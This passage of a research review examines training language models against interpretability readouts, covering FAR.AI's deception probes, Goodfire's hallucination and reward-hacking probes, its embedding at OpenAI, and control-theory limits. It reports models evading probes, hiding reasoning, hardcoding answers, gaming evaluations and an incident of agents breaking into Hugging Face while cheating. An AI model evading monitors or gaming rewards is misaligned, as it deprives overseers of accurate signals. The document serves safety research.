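Mowshowitz also warns about indirect pressure. If a monitor reveals a loophole in a training task and the developer closes it, the loopholes that remain are those the monitor can't detect. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

The warning has held up well. Some of FAR.AI's models evaded the detector, and the Countdown model's probe score rose to 0.99 while its accuracy fell. The table above supports both halves of Yudkowsky's claim, since the probe penalty increases both the honest share and the undetected share. But the proportions depend on the settings, and his argument doesn't predict them. Justifying an absolute ban would require showing that the undetected share always comes to dominate, and FAR.AI's honest models are evidence against that, at least on one coding task.

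Training only on outputs doesn't keep the inspection tools working either. FAR.AI's general probes failed in a run that followed Mowshowitz's rule exactly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports a similar result for written reasoning. When researchers penalised only bad outputs, the model could generalise from making its outputs look safe to making its reasoning look safe. Because each output depends on the reasoning before it, rewarding safe-looking outputs also reinforced whatever reasoning tended to precede them.

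Leaving the internals out of training also carries a risk. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that training on outputs guarantees nothing about the process behind them, so a model with bad aims could produce every answer the developer wants. This is true, but it supports training on internals only if the readings stay accurate under that training.

The Aether review argues that probes are safer to train against than monitors of written reasoning. A developer can hold out other probes, fitted to different data or layers, and fit new ones after training. If a penalty moves a computation from the written reasoning into the activations, every monitor that reads the text will miss it. OpenAI's result may therefore overstate the danger of using probes. But this advantage is limited, because the probes that FAR.AI refitted after training helped only if they had examples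 of the exact fault.

### Interpretability as a test set

Much of the worry about training on readouts comes from a plan to use them to test models instead. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that interpretability should work like a test set, the examples that researchers hold back from training to get an unbiased measure of what a model has learned. He imagines something like a brain scan that checks a finished model for deception, power-seeking and other faults. The scan would be independent evidence because training had never rewarded the model for passing it.

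Amodei concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on interpretability outputs. He says they should also avoid consulting the scan too often during one production run, because each time they adjust the training in response, a little information about the test leaks into the model. He thinks this leak is much slower than the one from direct training.

Closed-loop control conflicts with reserving a readout for independent inspection. A controller has to measure constantly and act on every reading, but a readout used for inspection, like a test set, keeps its value because developers rarely consult it. A laboratory that wants both therefore needs at least two readouts.

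In Goodfire's essay, McGrath replies by proposing that developers train with some tools and test with others. Training tools run at every step, so they must use little compute, and he suggests sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition. A developer tests a model thoroughly only once before release, so the tests can be slow and use a lot of compute. For testing, he suggests activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period.

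How much this helps depends on whether the training probe and the audit tool miss the same deceptive answers. Suppose a model would give 100 deceptive answers and the probe detects 90 of them. If training eliminates those 90, 10 remain. An audit tool that also detects 90%, and whose misses are independent of the probe's, will find about nine of the ten. If it misses the same answers as the probe, it will find none, and the developer will see the same audit result as for an honest model.

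McGrath concedes in a footnote that the most successful tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent things, so if one of them can't express a computation, the others may also miss it. He therefore puts more hope in activation oracles and similar tools, which can in principle read a wider range of representations. The refitted-projection experiment by Fel and colleagues gives him a little support, since a nonlinear probe found the feature that a linear one missed.

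FAR.AI's drift result is less encouraging, because general deception probes failed even though nobody had trained against them. A developer might well hold back such a probe for the final test, but keeping it out of the reward only protects it from the damage caused by training against it. The Aether review also distinguishes measures that share blind spots from measures that get worse together when a developer optimises one of them. Researchers at Aether are trying to measure both effects, and until someone has, a developer can't know how independent two tools are.

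Researchers also disagree about how much such training puts at risk. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who helped develop concept ablation fine-tuning, questions whether interpretability works as a test set yet. Its author doesn't trust any existing lie detector and describes Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model reports as experimental. On this view, a ban would protect a test that nobody yet relies on and prevent research into a method that might work. The reply is that a test set has to stay clean even before it becomes useful. But that argument applies to production models and gives little reason to avoid experiments on small ones.

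The greater concern in the same post is refitting the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. After training against a frozen probe, the developer may still be able to fit a new one. Repeatedly refitting the probe and training against each new version pushes the model away from having readable representations at all. A commenter disagrees, arguing that if a model has shifted its representations in a way that a new linear probe can follow, it will probably keep shifting them that way.

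The evidence doesn't settle this. FAR.AI found that refitting the probe made little difference to whether models ended up honest. In the experiment described in the previous section, where the gradient ran through the probe, refitting largely prevented evasion. Neither finding shows whether other tools could still read the model afterwards, which is the concern raised in the post.

### Whether the reward reaches what the probe reads

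Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, thinks that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models but not about every possible learning system. His counterexample is the human brain. People tend to feel good when they believe that a friend is happy, even if the friend is too far away to see. Byrnes infers that some part of the brain reads beliefs and converts them into reward, which amounts to training on an interpretability readout.

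He explains why this doesn't immediately ruin the readout by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified picture, a desire is a linear score on beliefs:

desire = w₁ × belief₁ + w₂ × belief₂ + …

Rewards change the weights w, while beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong. Suppose a woman feels bad because she believes her friend is ill. Her reward system can't directly rewrite that belief to stop the bad feeling, because the belief depends on what she sees and hears. But it can make her want to visit her friend and bring soup.

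Byrnes sums this up as "The loop doesn't close", meaning that no gradient runs from the reward back into the beliefs it depends on. In control terms the loop is still closed, because the reward changes what the woman does, and her actions change what she later believes. But this feedback passes through the world, and the controller cannot directly modify the sensor. A language model lacks this separation, because the same weights produce the activations that a probe reads and the behaviour that the reward is meant to change.

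A few days after publishing, Byrnes added a correction saying that a system may already have a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the alarm. The reward won't create the plan, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward will make it more common. The system might also reach the plan by small steps, each slightly better rewarded than the last.

FAR.AI's proof suggests that language models have more of this protection than Byrnes says they do, even when the probe reads the model being trained. The failures that the penalty encouraged in FAR.AI's models are the kind Byrnes describes in his correction, where training selects among text the model can already write.

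Goodfire goes further by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so training can't change the activations that a given text produces in that copy. The model can still get a better score from the probe by changing what it writes, as the Countdown model did.

Byrnes's argument also leaves out drift. He considers how the reward affects the part being read, but FAR.AI's general probes lost their accuracy even when they had no influence on the reward. In a language model, anything that changes the shared weights can change the reading.

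A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests creating the missing separation with gradient routing, so that rewards based on internals would update only the weights responsible for desires and not those responsible for beliefs. The commenter adds that it is unclear whether a language model has such weights, or whether a developer could create them without making the model less capable. Byrnes doesn't claim the brain's arrangement is reliable. He thinks people often learn to avoid thoughts that would trigger an unpleasant social feeling, which is much the same kind of evasion.

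### Goodfire's plans and its founders' advice

Some of the people who argue about these methods on LessWrong agree on most of the science but disagree about Goodfire. In the comments on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, one critic objects to what they believe is Goodfire's business plan, helping leading AI companies train on model internals for money, but not to the research. The critic can't see what else would justify a valuation of more than $1.2 billion. The post's author doubts that this is the main plan, based on conversations with the company, and points to Goodfire's customers in science.

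The author also argues that adding interpretability to a leading company's training system would be so troublesome that nobody will do it soon. Another commenter estimates a few days' work. For rewards from a probe, a few days seems closer to the truth, because the method needs only an extra pass through a model and a small classifier. The author partly concedes this. Someone in the same discussion notes that a reward model with a linear output is close to a probe on the last layer, and that laboratories have trained against reward models without obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison is loose, because a reward model usually processes text in a separate network, as Goodfire's frozen copy does.

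Another commenter worries that if a method appears to cure reward hacking, companies may adopt it unless someone has shown that it hides the problem, and that by then they may have no detector left that they can trust. The history of chain-of-thought monitoring offers some support for this worry, because it took a full study from OpenAI to make the case against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

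The dispute revived in July 2026, when Goodfire opened a private beta of Silico and described using the platform to reproduce its hallucination method. Critics on social media called this "the forbidden technique", and the Aether review responded to them. The review argues that developers may train on internals as long as they keep validation measures that don't correlate with the ones they train on. Goodfire is bringing the method into a commercial product, but the launch isn't evidence that any leading AI company plans to use it.

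Goodfire's founders were more cautious than their critics sometimes suggest. McGrath advised against using the methods on a frontier model until serious auditing games had shown that people could find faults in a model trained this way at least as well as in an ordinary one. Amodei's essay describes such a game at Anthropic, in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, some of them with interpretability tools.

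Balsam advised against using the techniques to make a model less deceptive, and said it might turn out that nobody should ever use them for that. Goodfire was applying them to problems like hallucination, where the stakes are low and the company can measure the result carefully. He added that making models impossible to monitor would damage Goodfire's business, because it sells tools for monitoring models in use.

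McGrath knew of FAR.AI's results when he gave this advice, and he praised the work. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that deception detectors are viable training signals for tasks prone to reward hacking, which sounds like the opposite of what Balsam recommends. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that FAR.AI could inspect each program for hardcoding and so knew which models had become honest, while a company training a frontier model not to deceive would have no such check. FAR.AI's perfect score with a new probe doesn't meet McGrath's condition either, because that probe learned from labelled examples of the fault, and auditors in an auditing game have to find the fault without them.

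## Reading models inside a frontier laboratory's training runs

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire's researchers would work inside the company and help monitor its training runs. OpenAI plans to use Goodfire's tools while training its own models, which the Silico launch had left open for any leading AI company. Goodfire will supply the readings and OpenAI's researchers will decide what to do about them, so any control loop will include human decisions.

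### Goodfire at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside groups. The others are Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers; METR, an independent evaluator; and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Depending on its task, a group may see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. The list covers all four groups, so Goodfire may not see everything on it.

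According to a description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to analyse model internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Monitoring and debugging needn't feed anything back into training. "Alignment" is vaguer, and could include changing the data or the reward in response to a readout. McGrath advised against doing this with frontier models until auditing games had shown it to be safe.

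The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The arrangement helps with closing a loop, since the people who read the findings can change the run, but it also makes whatever Goodfire publishes weaker as independent evidence. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that after security breaches in the summer, OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, which Anthropic backs.

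Two of the other groups, Transluce and Apollo, have described their publication terms in more detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can request redactions and that Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before it uses anything an employee said. These aren't Goodfire's terms, but if Goodfire had Transluce's restriction on internal models, it couldn't publish anything about a model that was still in training.

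Reporting since the announcement has focused on evaluators' access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had complained that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a conclusion.

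METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using samples from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. If Goodfire read the model's internals in the same run, OpenAI could check Goodfire's readings against the behaviour METR had examined.

Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, but Amodei wants to keep interpretability largely as a test set. This limits how far the company would let readouts guide a production run. Google already runs activation probes on the public versions of Gemini to detect misuse, which shows that such probes can work at very large scale. However, they read a finished model while it answers users and don't affect what it learns.

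### A sensor for reward hacking

The hardcoded functions in FAR.AI's experiment were a small example of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers three of the most capable open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. On three common benchmarks for AI agents, the researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Their examples include copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem, which is plainly cheating. They also include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model could do while solving the problem honestly. A stricter definition would probably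 give lower rates.

The researchers took a difference of averages, as in activation steering, to find a direction in the activations from simple artificial code examples. They then searched for internet text that strongly activated it. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a program for converting aerial photographs into maps and back, which cheated by using a nearly invisible signal to hide the information it would need later. The direction therefore seems to track gaming a measure in general rather than a quirk of the code examples.

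The same passages suggest how false alarms could arise. An agent reviewing someone else's code for hardcoded answers might activate the direction strongly without cheating itself. To be useful, a probe has to distinguish the model's own cheating from cheating it only reads about.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning, and that they worked well beyond their training data. A separate study, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, also found that activations reliably distinguish reward hacking from ordinary behaviour in several model families. The signal often appeared early in the model's reasoning, which could let a developer stop an attempt before it finished. This doesn't show that the signal would give a warning early in training.

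A probe's flags may become less reliable as a correction succeeds, because there are fewer hacked attempts left to flag. Suppose a probe flags 90% of hacked attempts and 5% of honest ones. If half of 10,000 attempts are hacked, it flags 4,500 hacks and 250 honest attempts, so about 95% of its flags are right. If the developer then reduces hacking to 1%, it flags 90 hacks and 495 honest attempts. About 85% of its flags are now wrong, so a penalty based on them would fall mostly on honest attempts.

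The argument for probes is partly that they take less compute than having a second language model read the transcripts. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. If each had only 2,000 tokens, the second model would have to read nearly a trillion tokens, whereas a probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. A developer may not need either, though, on tasks where a simple check of the output reveals the cheating.

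Goodfire proposes using its probes to pause a run while a hack is in progress, and to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage hacking so that developers can fix them before training continues. Neither use puts the probe's score into the reward, so training doesn't directly reward the model for evading the probe. The model would still face the indirect pressure that Mowshowitz described towards loopholes the probe misses. Goodfire is still researching how much these interventions would reduce hacking, so the study so far provides evidence only about the probes as sensors, not about closed-loop control.

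### From a reading to a correction

Barez and colleagues describe a general procedure for acting on such readings during a run. The example in the table applies the procedure to a reward-hacking probe, using invented numbers.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Monitor a quantity at checkpoints | Measure the share of attempts that the probe flags |
| Define its acceptable range in advance, with the response to a breach | At most 2%; above that, go back one checkpoint and repair the tasks with the most flags |
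| Intervene when the quantity leaves the range | The share reaches 6%, so the team goes back, repairs the tasks and resumes |
| Re-evaluate | Check that hacking has fallen and doesn't return as training continues |

This is closed-loop control with a simple rule, like a thermostat that does nothing until the room gets too cold. Setting the range beforehand matters because a team weeks into a run will be tempted to accept 6%.

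The last step needs to check for more than the original fault, because correcting the data can have unexpected side effects. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make the model memorise more of what remained. Checking only the deleted information would not have revealed this problem.

According to the survey, no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale. Engineers do something similar using the loss, as when the K2-V2 team rolled back training after wide spikes, but the loss doesn't show what a model is learning. Published work that reads a model's internals demonstrates only individual steps of the procedure.

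Barez and colleagues write that the work on persona vectors covers each step for the fine-tuning stage. This somewhat overstates its coverage, because in the preventative steering experiments the researchers fixed the steering strength before the run and did not change it in response to a reading outside an agreed range.

### Warnings found after the fact

A monitor is more useful when a model's internals change before its behaviour does, as happens in some models. Barez and colleagues describe models that form circuits for recalling facts before they learn the facts, and others whose attention starts to follow sentence structure before their grammar suddenly improves.

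Nearly all this evidence is retrospective, however. Researchers finish training a model, work out which mechanism supports an ability, and then search the saved checkpoints for the moment when the mechanism formed. By then they know what to look for and roughly when. If they track 1,000 internal quantities, and each has a 1% chance of jumping just before the ability appears for unrelated reasons, about ten will look like early warnings by chance. Only predictions made before the outcome would show which signals are real, and such predictions remain rare for the abilities that matter to safety.

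One model in the survey predicts future reward hacking during training with an AUC of 0.82. Its inputs include the uncertainty of the reward model, how far the model being trained has moved from its starting point, and how varied its answers are. An AUC of 0.82 is useful for deciding which runs to inspect, but automatically correcting a run after each warning would cause many mistakes. The inputs also don't identify what the model is learning, so a developer couldn't tell from a warning which learned behavior to remove.

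EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate the chance of an exploit while it was still too rare to observe. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit likely, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. For example, if a model writes a particular opening once in 100,000 attempts and then exploits the task in half of those attempts, that opening accounts for one exploit in every 200,000 attempts.

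Early in training, these estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend still separated the exploits that later emerged from those that didn't, with a perfect AUC. The researchers warn that their setting may be easier than real ones and that the method needs testing in actual reinforcement learning runs. The method uses the model's outputs and probabilities rather than its activations, but it could provide the quantity for the first step of the procedure.

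### How late the correction arrives

Suppose a model initially hacks 0.1% of its attempts, the odds of hacking double every 20 training steps, and the developer sets a limit of 1%. The share of hacked attempts passes the limit at step 67. The team saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a person needs the time of another 100 steps to read the report, decide what to do and change the run.

| Who corrects the run | Step | Attempts hacked by then |
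|---|---|---|
| A program that checks every step | 67 | 1.0% |
| A program that checks every checkpoint | 100 | 3.1% |
| A person who acts on the checkpoint report | 200 | 50.6% |

If each step takes five minutes, the person has acted within about eight hours of the checkpoint, which is fast for an organisation, but by then half of the attempts are already hacked. The result depends heavily on how quickly the fault grows. If the odds double every 200 steps instead, the share of hacked attempts passes the limit at step 667. A person acting on the next checkpoint report would intervene at step 800, when 1.6% of attempts are hacked, which is quick enough for a fault that grows at this rate.

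Formal assessments take much longer. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, or about 12,000 steps at the same speed, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot. Their final reports can improve later runs, so these assessments are a form of McGrath's "guess-and-check". Goodfire's researchers could do better because they work inside OpenAI and can tell its engineers about a problem without waiting for a report.

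The cost of a reading also affects the delay. Goodfire estimates that the budget for its hallucination training, which ran for about 360 steps, would have covered only three to five steps with a language-model judge. Spacing those steps evenly over the run would give one full set of readings every 72 to 120 steps. Judging a small sample at every step would be enough to track a rate, but not to score every answer.

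A fast control loop can quickly damage a model when the sensor is wrong. The Countdown model lost much of its accuracy after only 99 steps of training on a misleading probe score. A person reading a report might have noticed that the scores were implausibly high. A developer could combine automatic speed with human judgment by letting a program pause the run at once and leaving the correction to a person, though the computers would sit idle in the meantime.

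Returning to an earlier checkpoint can also make up for a late correction. In the example, the first checkpoint, at step 100, comes after the breach, so the person who acts at step 200 has to restart from step 0. The delay wastes 200 steps of computation, but the fault needn't remain in the model. This works only while the damage is confined to the weights. Restoring an older copy of the model wouldn't have undone the Hugging Face break-in, for example. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

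## What the cases share, and where the control analogy fails

Goodfire's monitoring at OpenAI is the latest of several attempts to act on a reading of a model's internals. The table sorts the main ones by the kind of control they use. "Closed" means a measurement taken during a run changes what happens later in that run.

| Case | What is read | When | What is changed | Target | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
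| Preventative steering | Trait level in the finished model | After the run | Activations, by a fixed amount | Trait absent once the vector is gone | Open |
| Predictive data debugging | Features and refusal scores of paired answers | Before the run | Training pairs, or an offset in the loss | Fewer harmful answers | Feedforward |
| Gradient routing | Labels on the text | Before the run | Which weights each text updates | Unwanted knowledge in removable weights | Feedforward |
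| Patterning | How internal quantities respond to each example | Before the new run | Weight of each example in the data | A chosen shift in those quantities | Feedforward |
| Penalty on bird backgrounds | Direction that represents the background | Every 50 steps | Loss | Output independent of the background | Closed |
| Hallucination rewards | A frozen copy's activations on the text | Every step | Reward | False claims corrected or retracted | Closed around the text |
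| Deception penalty | The trained model's activations | Every step | Reward | Low deception score | Closed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internals of models in training | During the run | Whatever OpenAI's staff decide | Unpublished | Closed if staff act in time |
| McGrath's proposal | Features an update would strengthen | Every step | Which changes the model keeps | A written constitution | Closed, but untested |
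| Robot steering | Height or speed of the arm | Every movement | Strength of ten neurons | A number | Closed, with fixed weights |

In the three closed loops that researchers have used to train a model, the sensor reads either a score for an answer or the influence of one concept chosen in advance. McGrath wants a sensor that reads whatever the model is about to learn from an update, including things nobody thought to look for. That is much harder, and closing the loop wouldn't be enough, because a feedback controller also needs a sensor that measures the right thing, an actuator that can move the system to the target, a target it can compare with the reading, and enough time to act.

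### What a readout can observe

A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some period are enough to work out its whole state. Several readings can reveal a state that a single reading can't. Suppose a sensor reads the sum of two hidden numbers, and the first number halves at every step while the second stays constant. If the readings are 1 and then 0.7, the halving removed 0.3, so the numbers began as 0.6 and 0.4. If both numbers stayed constant, the sensor would read 1 forever, and more readings would not distinguish 0.6 and 0.4 from 0.1 and 0.9.

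By this definition, a network in training is easier to observe than a heated house, because engineers can copy every weight exactly at any moment. But they have no rule for working out from the weights the property they care about, such as whether the model will flatter customers on subjects it never saw in training. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

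A controller doesn't need a readout of the whole rule. A thermostat works without measuring the temperature of the walls, and a readout that tracked only flattery would be enough to control flattery. Two large interpretability teams have moved towards this narrower aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's team in December 2025, describes a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts. One of the team's reasons is that it needs to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, and McGrath's loop requires a similar reading.

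### Neurons or sparse autoencoders

Researchers disagree about which units to read. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a single activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Early studies found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated concepts, such as one in an image model that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share the same neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts.

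Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He thinks most neurons start with one job and grow related offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

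*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper also comes from Goodfire, and its co-authors include McGrath and Cammarata. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A language model given a written description of each neuron predicted whether the neuron would fire on a given passage with 95% accuracy, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier.

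Researchers outside Goodfire have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the Gospel of John, but promotes the name "John" in both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

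*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons as sensors and actuators. It reports that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. A probe is therefore still the better sensor for a fault that developers can already label. Neurons are more promising for faults without labels, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

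Neurons would also suit McGrath's loop because training updates their input and output weights directly, whereas a sparse autoencoder must be fitted to the model and refitted as the model changes. Neuron labels can still become outdated. A description of the "iy" neuron written early in training would have been wrong later. This may matter less in post-training, because Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining.

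In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) questions how far Goodfire's results extend and asks for tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's rules, and on patterns the model must learn from the prompt. An explanation of a neuron should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. These are good tests for a training sensor, because a controller pushes a model towards text unlike the text researchers used to label its neurons.

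The averages also hide rare faults. A 2.9% rise in loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about a behaviour that appears once in a million answers. If 3% of a million neurons remain unexplained, that is 30,000 neurons. In the two-weight model of pirate speech, the model could learn the whole behaviour through a single unmonitored weight.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of sensor, whose output is sentences. One copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't written this down. The descriptions would suit McGrath's judge, which already takes text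 as input. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true.

### What the interventions can reach

A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. A network meets this strict definition because a developer can overwrite every weight. But no one knows what values to write, so developers work with a few adjustable quantities, such as a steering coefficient, the strength of a penalty, or the amount of each kind of data.

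One adjustable quantity generally can't hold two outputs at separate targets. Suppose each unit of a penalty lowers the rate of harmful answers by 2 percentage points and the rate of answers to harmless requests by 3. A developer who wants to cut harmful answers by 4 points without refusing more harmless requests can't do it with the penalty alone, because the 2 units needed would also cut answers to harmless requests by 6 points. Reward shaping had the same problem in Olmo 3 7B, where a single number λ changed refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

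A second input with a different mix of effects solves the problem. If each unit of extra data on harmless requests raises harmless answers by 2 points and harmful answers by 0.5, the developer needs x units of penalty and y units of data:

−2x + 0.5y = −4

−3x + 2y = 0

The solution is x = 3.2 and y = 4.8. As in patterning, the more alike the two inputs' effects are, the larger and less reliable the amounts become.

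An intervention's effect can change as its strength increases. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. If a controller using this vector measured too little of the first task's behaviour and increased the strength, it would steer the model towards a different task. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one.

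Hewitt trained these vectors to show that such effects are possible, so they aren't evidence that ordinary persona vectors behave this way. But a developer shouldn't assume that doubling the strength doubles the effect. In the audit by Tang and colleagues, weaker steering made one model safer, and the strongest steering undid part of that gain.

### A target without a unit

A thermostat's target is a number that any accurate thermometer can check. The hallucination training had a similar target when its controller was set to 40% retractions. "Good values" has no unit and no agreed method of measurement. McGrath would state the target as a constitution and have a language model interpret it, so the effective setpoint would be that judge's decision on each update. If two judges read the same constitution and disagreed about an update, no reference instrument could settle the disagreement.

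In his essay for Goodfire, McGrath expects broad traits such as helpfulness, verbosity and caution to be relatively easy to detect and shape with current tools, but someone must still decide how much caution is right. He also hopes that intentional design will let researchers measure progress in interpretability directly, by whether its tools make training produce the desired result. This measure works well for hallucinations, which a web search can check. For values, developers would first have to agree on how to recognise the desired result.

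Choosing a target is difficult even when every quantity is measurable. After filtering, Olmo 3 7B gave harmful answers to 5.8% of harmful requests and refused 6.8% of harmless ones. After reward shaping, the figures were 1.4% and 19.6%. Let v be how many percentage points of needless refusal are as bad as one point of harmful answers. The total costs are

filtering: 5.8v + 6.8

reward shaping: 1.4v + 19.6

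Filtering and reward shaping are equal at v = 2.9. A developer who sets v at 2 should choose filtering, and one who sets it at 10 should choose reward shaping. The right v depends partly on how often real users make each kind of request, which can be measured, and partly on how bad each mistake is, which is a matter of judgment.

### When the sensor is wrong

Feedback in the system y = u + d made the miss smaller as the gain K increased. That calculation assumed a perfect sensor. Suppose instead that the sensor always reads b too high:

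u = r + K(r − y − b)

Putting this into y = u + d and collecting terms gives (1 + K)(y − r) = d − Kb, so the miss is

y − r = (d − Kb) / (1 + K)

With a disturbance of 10 and a sensor that reads 2 too high, the results are:

| Gain K | Real miss | Miss shown by the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 99 | −1.88 | 0.12 |

At K = 5 the two errors happen to cancel. Above that, the real miss grows while the readings get steadily closer to the target, so an engineer who looked only at the readings would choose K = 99. As K increases further, the miss approaches −b, because strong feedback nearly eliminates the disturbance but leaves the sensor's error. Integral action makes the miss exactly −b, because it keeps adjusting the input until the reading equals the target, which leaves the output 2 too low.

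Training harder against a probe is like raising a controller's gain. If a deception probe also gives high scores to honest expressions of doubt, a mild penalty might remove much of the deception and only a little of the doubt. A strong penalty could teach the model to sound certain about everything while the probe's average score kept improving.

A homeowner can detect a faulty thermostat by comparing it with a second thermometer. Web searches provided a similar independent check in the hallucination experiment, but there may be no trusted independent check for deception by a capable model.

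### When training changes the sensor

The error b was constant in that calculation, but training can change it, as it did for the general deception probes in FAR.AI's experiment.

Suppose each correction changes the reading by its full amount but the real behaviour by only 70% of that. If both start 10 above target, the controller stops after a total correction of 10, when the reading is on target. The behaviour has moved by only 7, so it is still 3 above target. A higher gain or a longer run would not help, because the measured error is already zero. In the more extreme case of the Countdown model, the reading improved while the behaviour got worse.

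McGrath writes that Goodfire's reward probe, which reads a frozen copy of the model, kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Freezing the copy keeps the sensor constant, but the text it scores can still change during training.

A model might also learn to shift a reading while running, with its weights fixed. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, using four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score, without explaining how they calculated it. After each of 50 turns, they gave the model its score, which came from a probe on its activations. Since the sentence never changed, the model could raise the score only by changing its internal state.

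The models showed statistically significant control in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. This is mildly reassuring about monitors for finished models. It has little bearing on training, because weight updates change the activations directly, even if the model has no information about the sensor.

### Late and strong corrections

A delay limits how strongly a controller can safely correct. If the integral controller that moves its input by half the error at each step gets readings that are three steps old, it keeps correcting after the error is gone. The error goes from 10 to 5, 0, −5, −10 and −12.5, then swings back up to 15, and each later swing is larger. If the controller corrects by a tenth of the error instead, the error falls smoothly towards zero.

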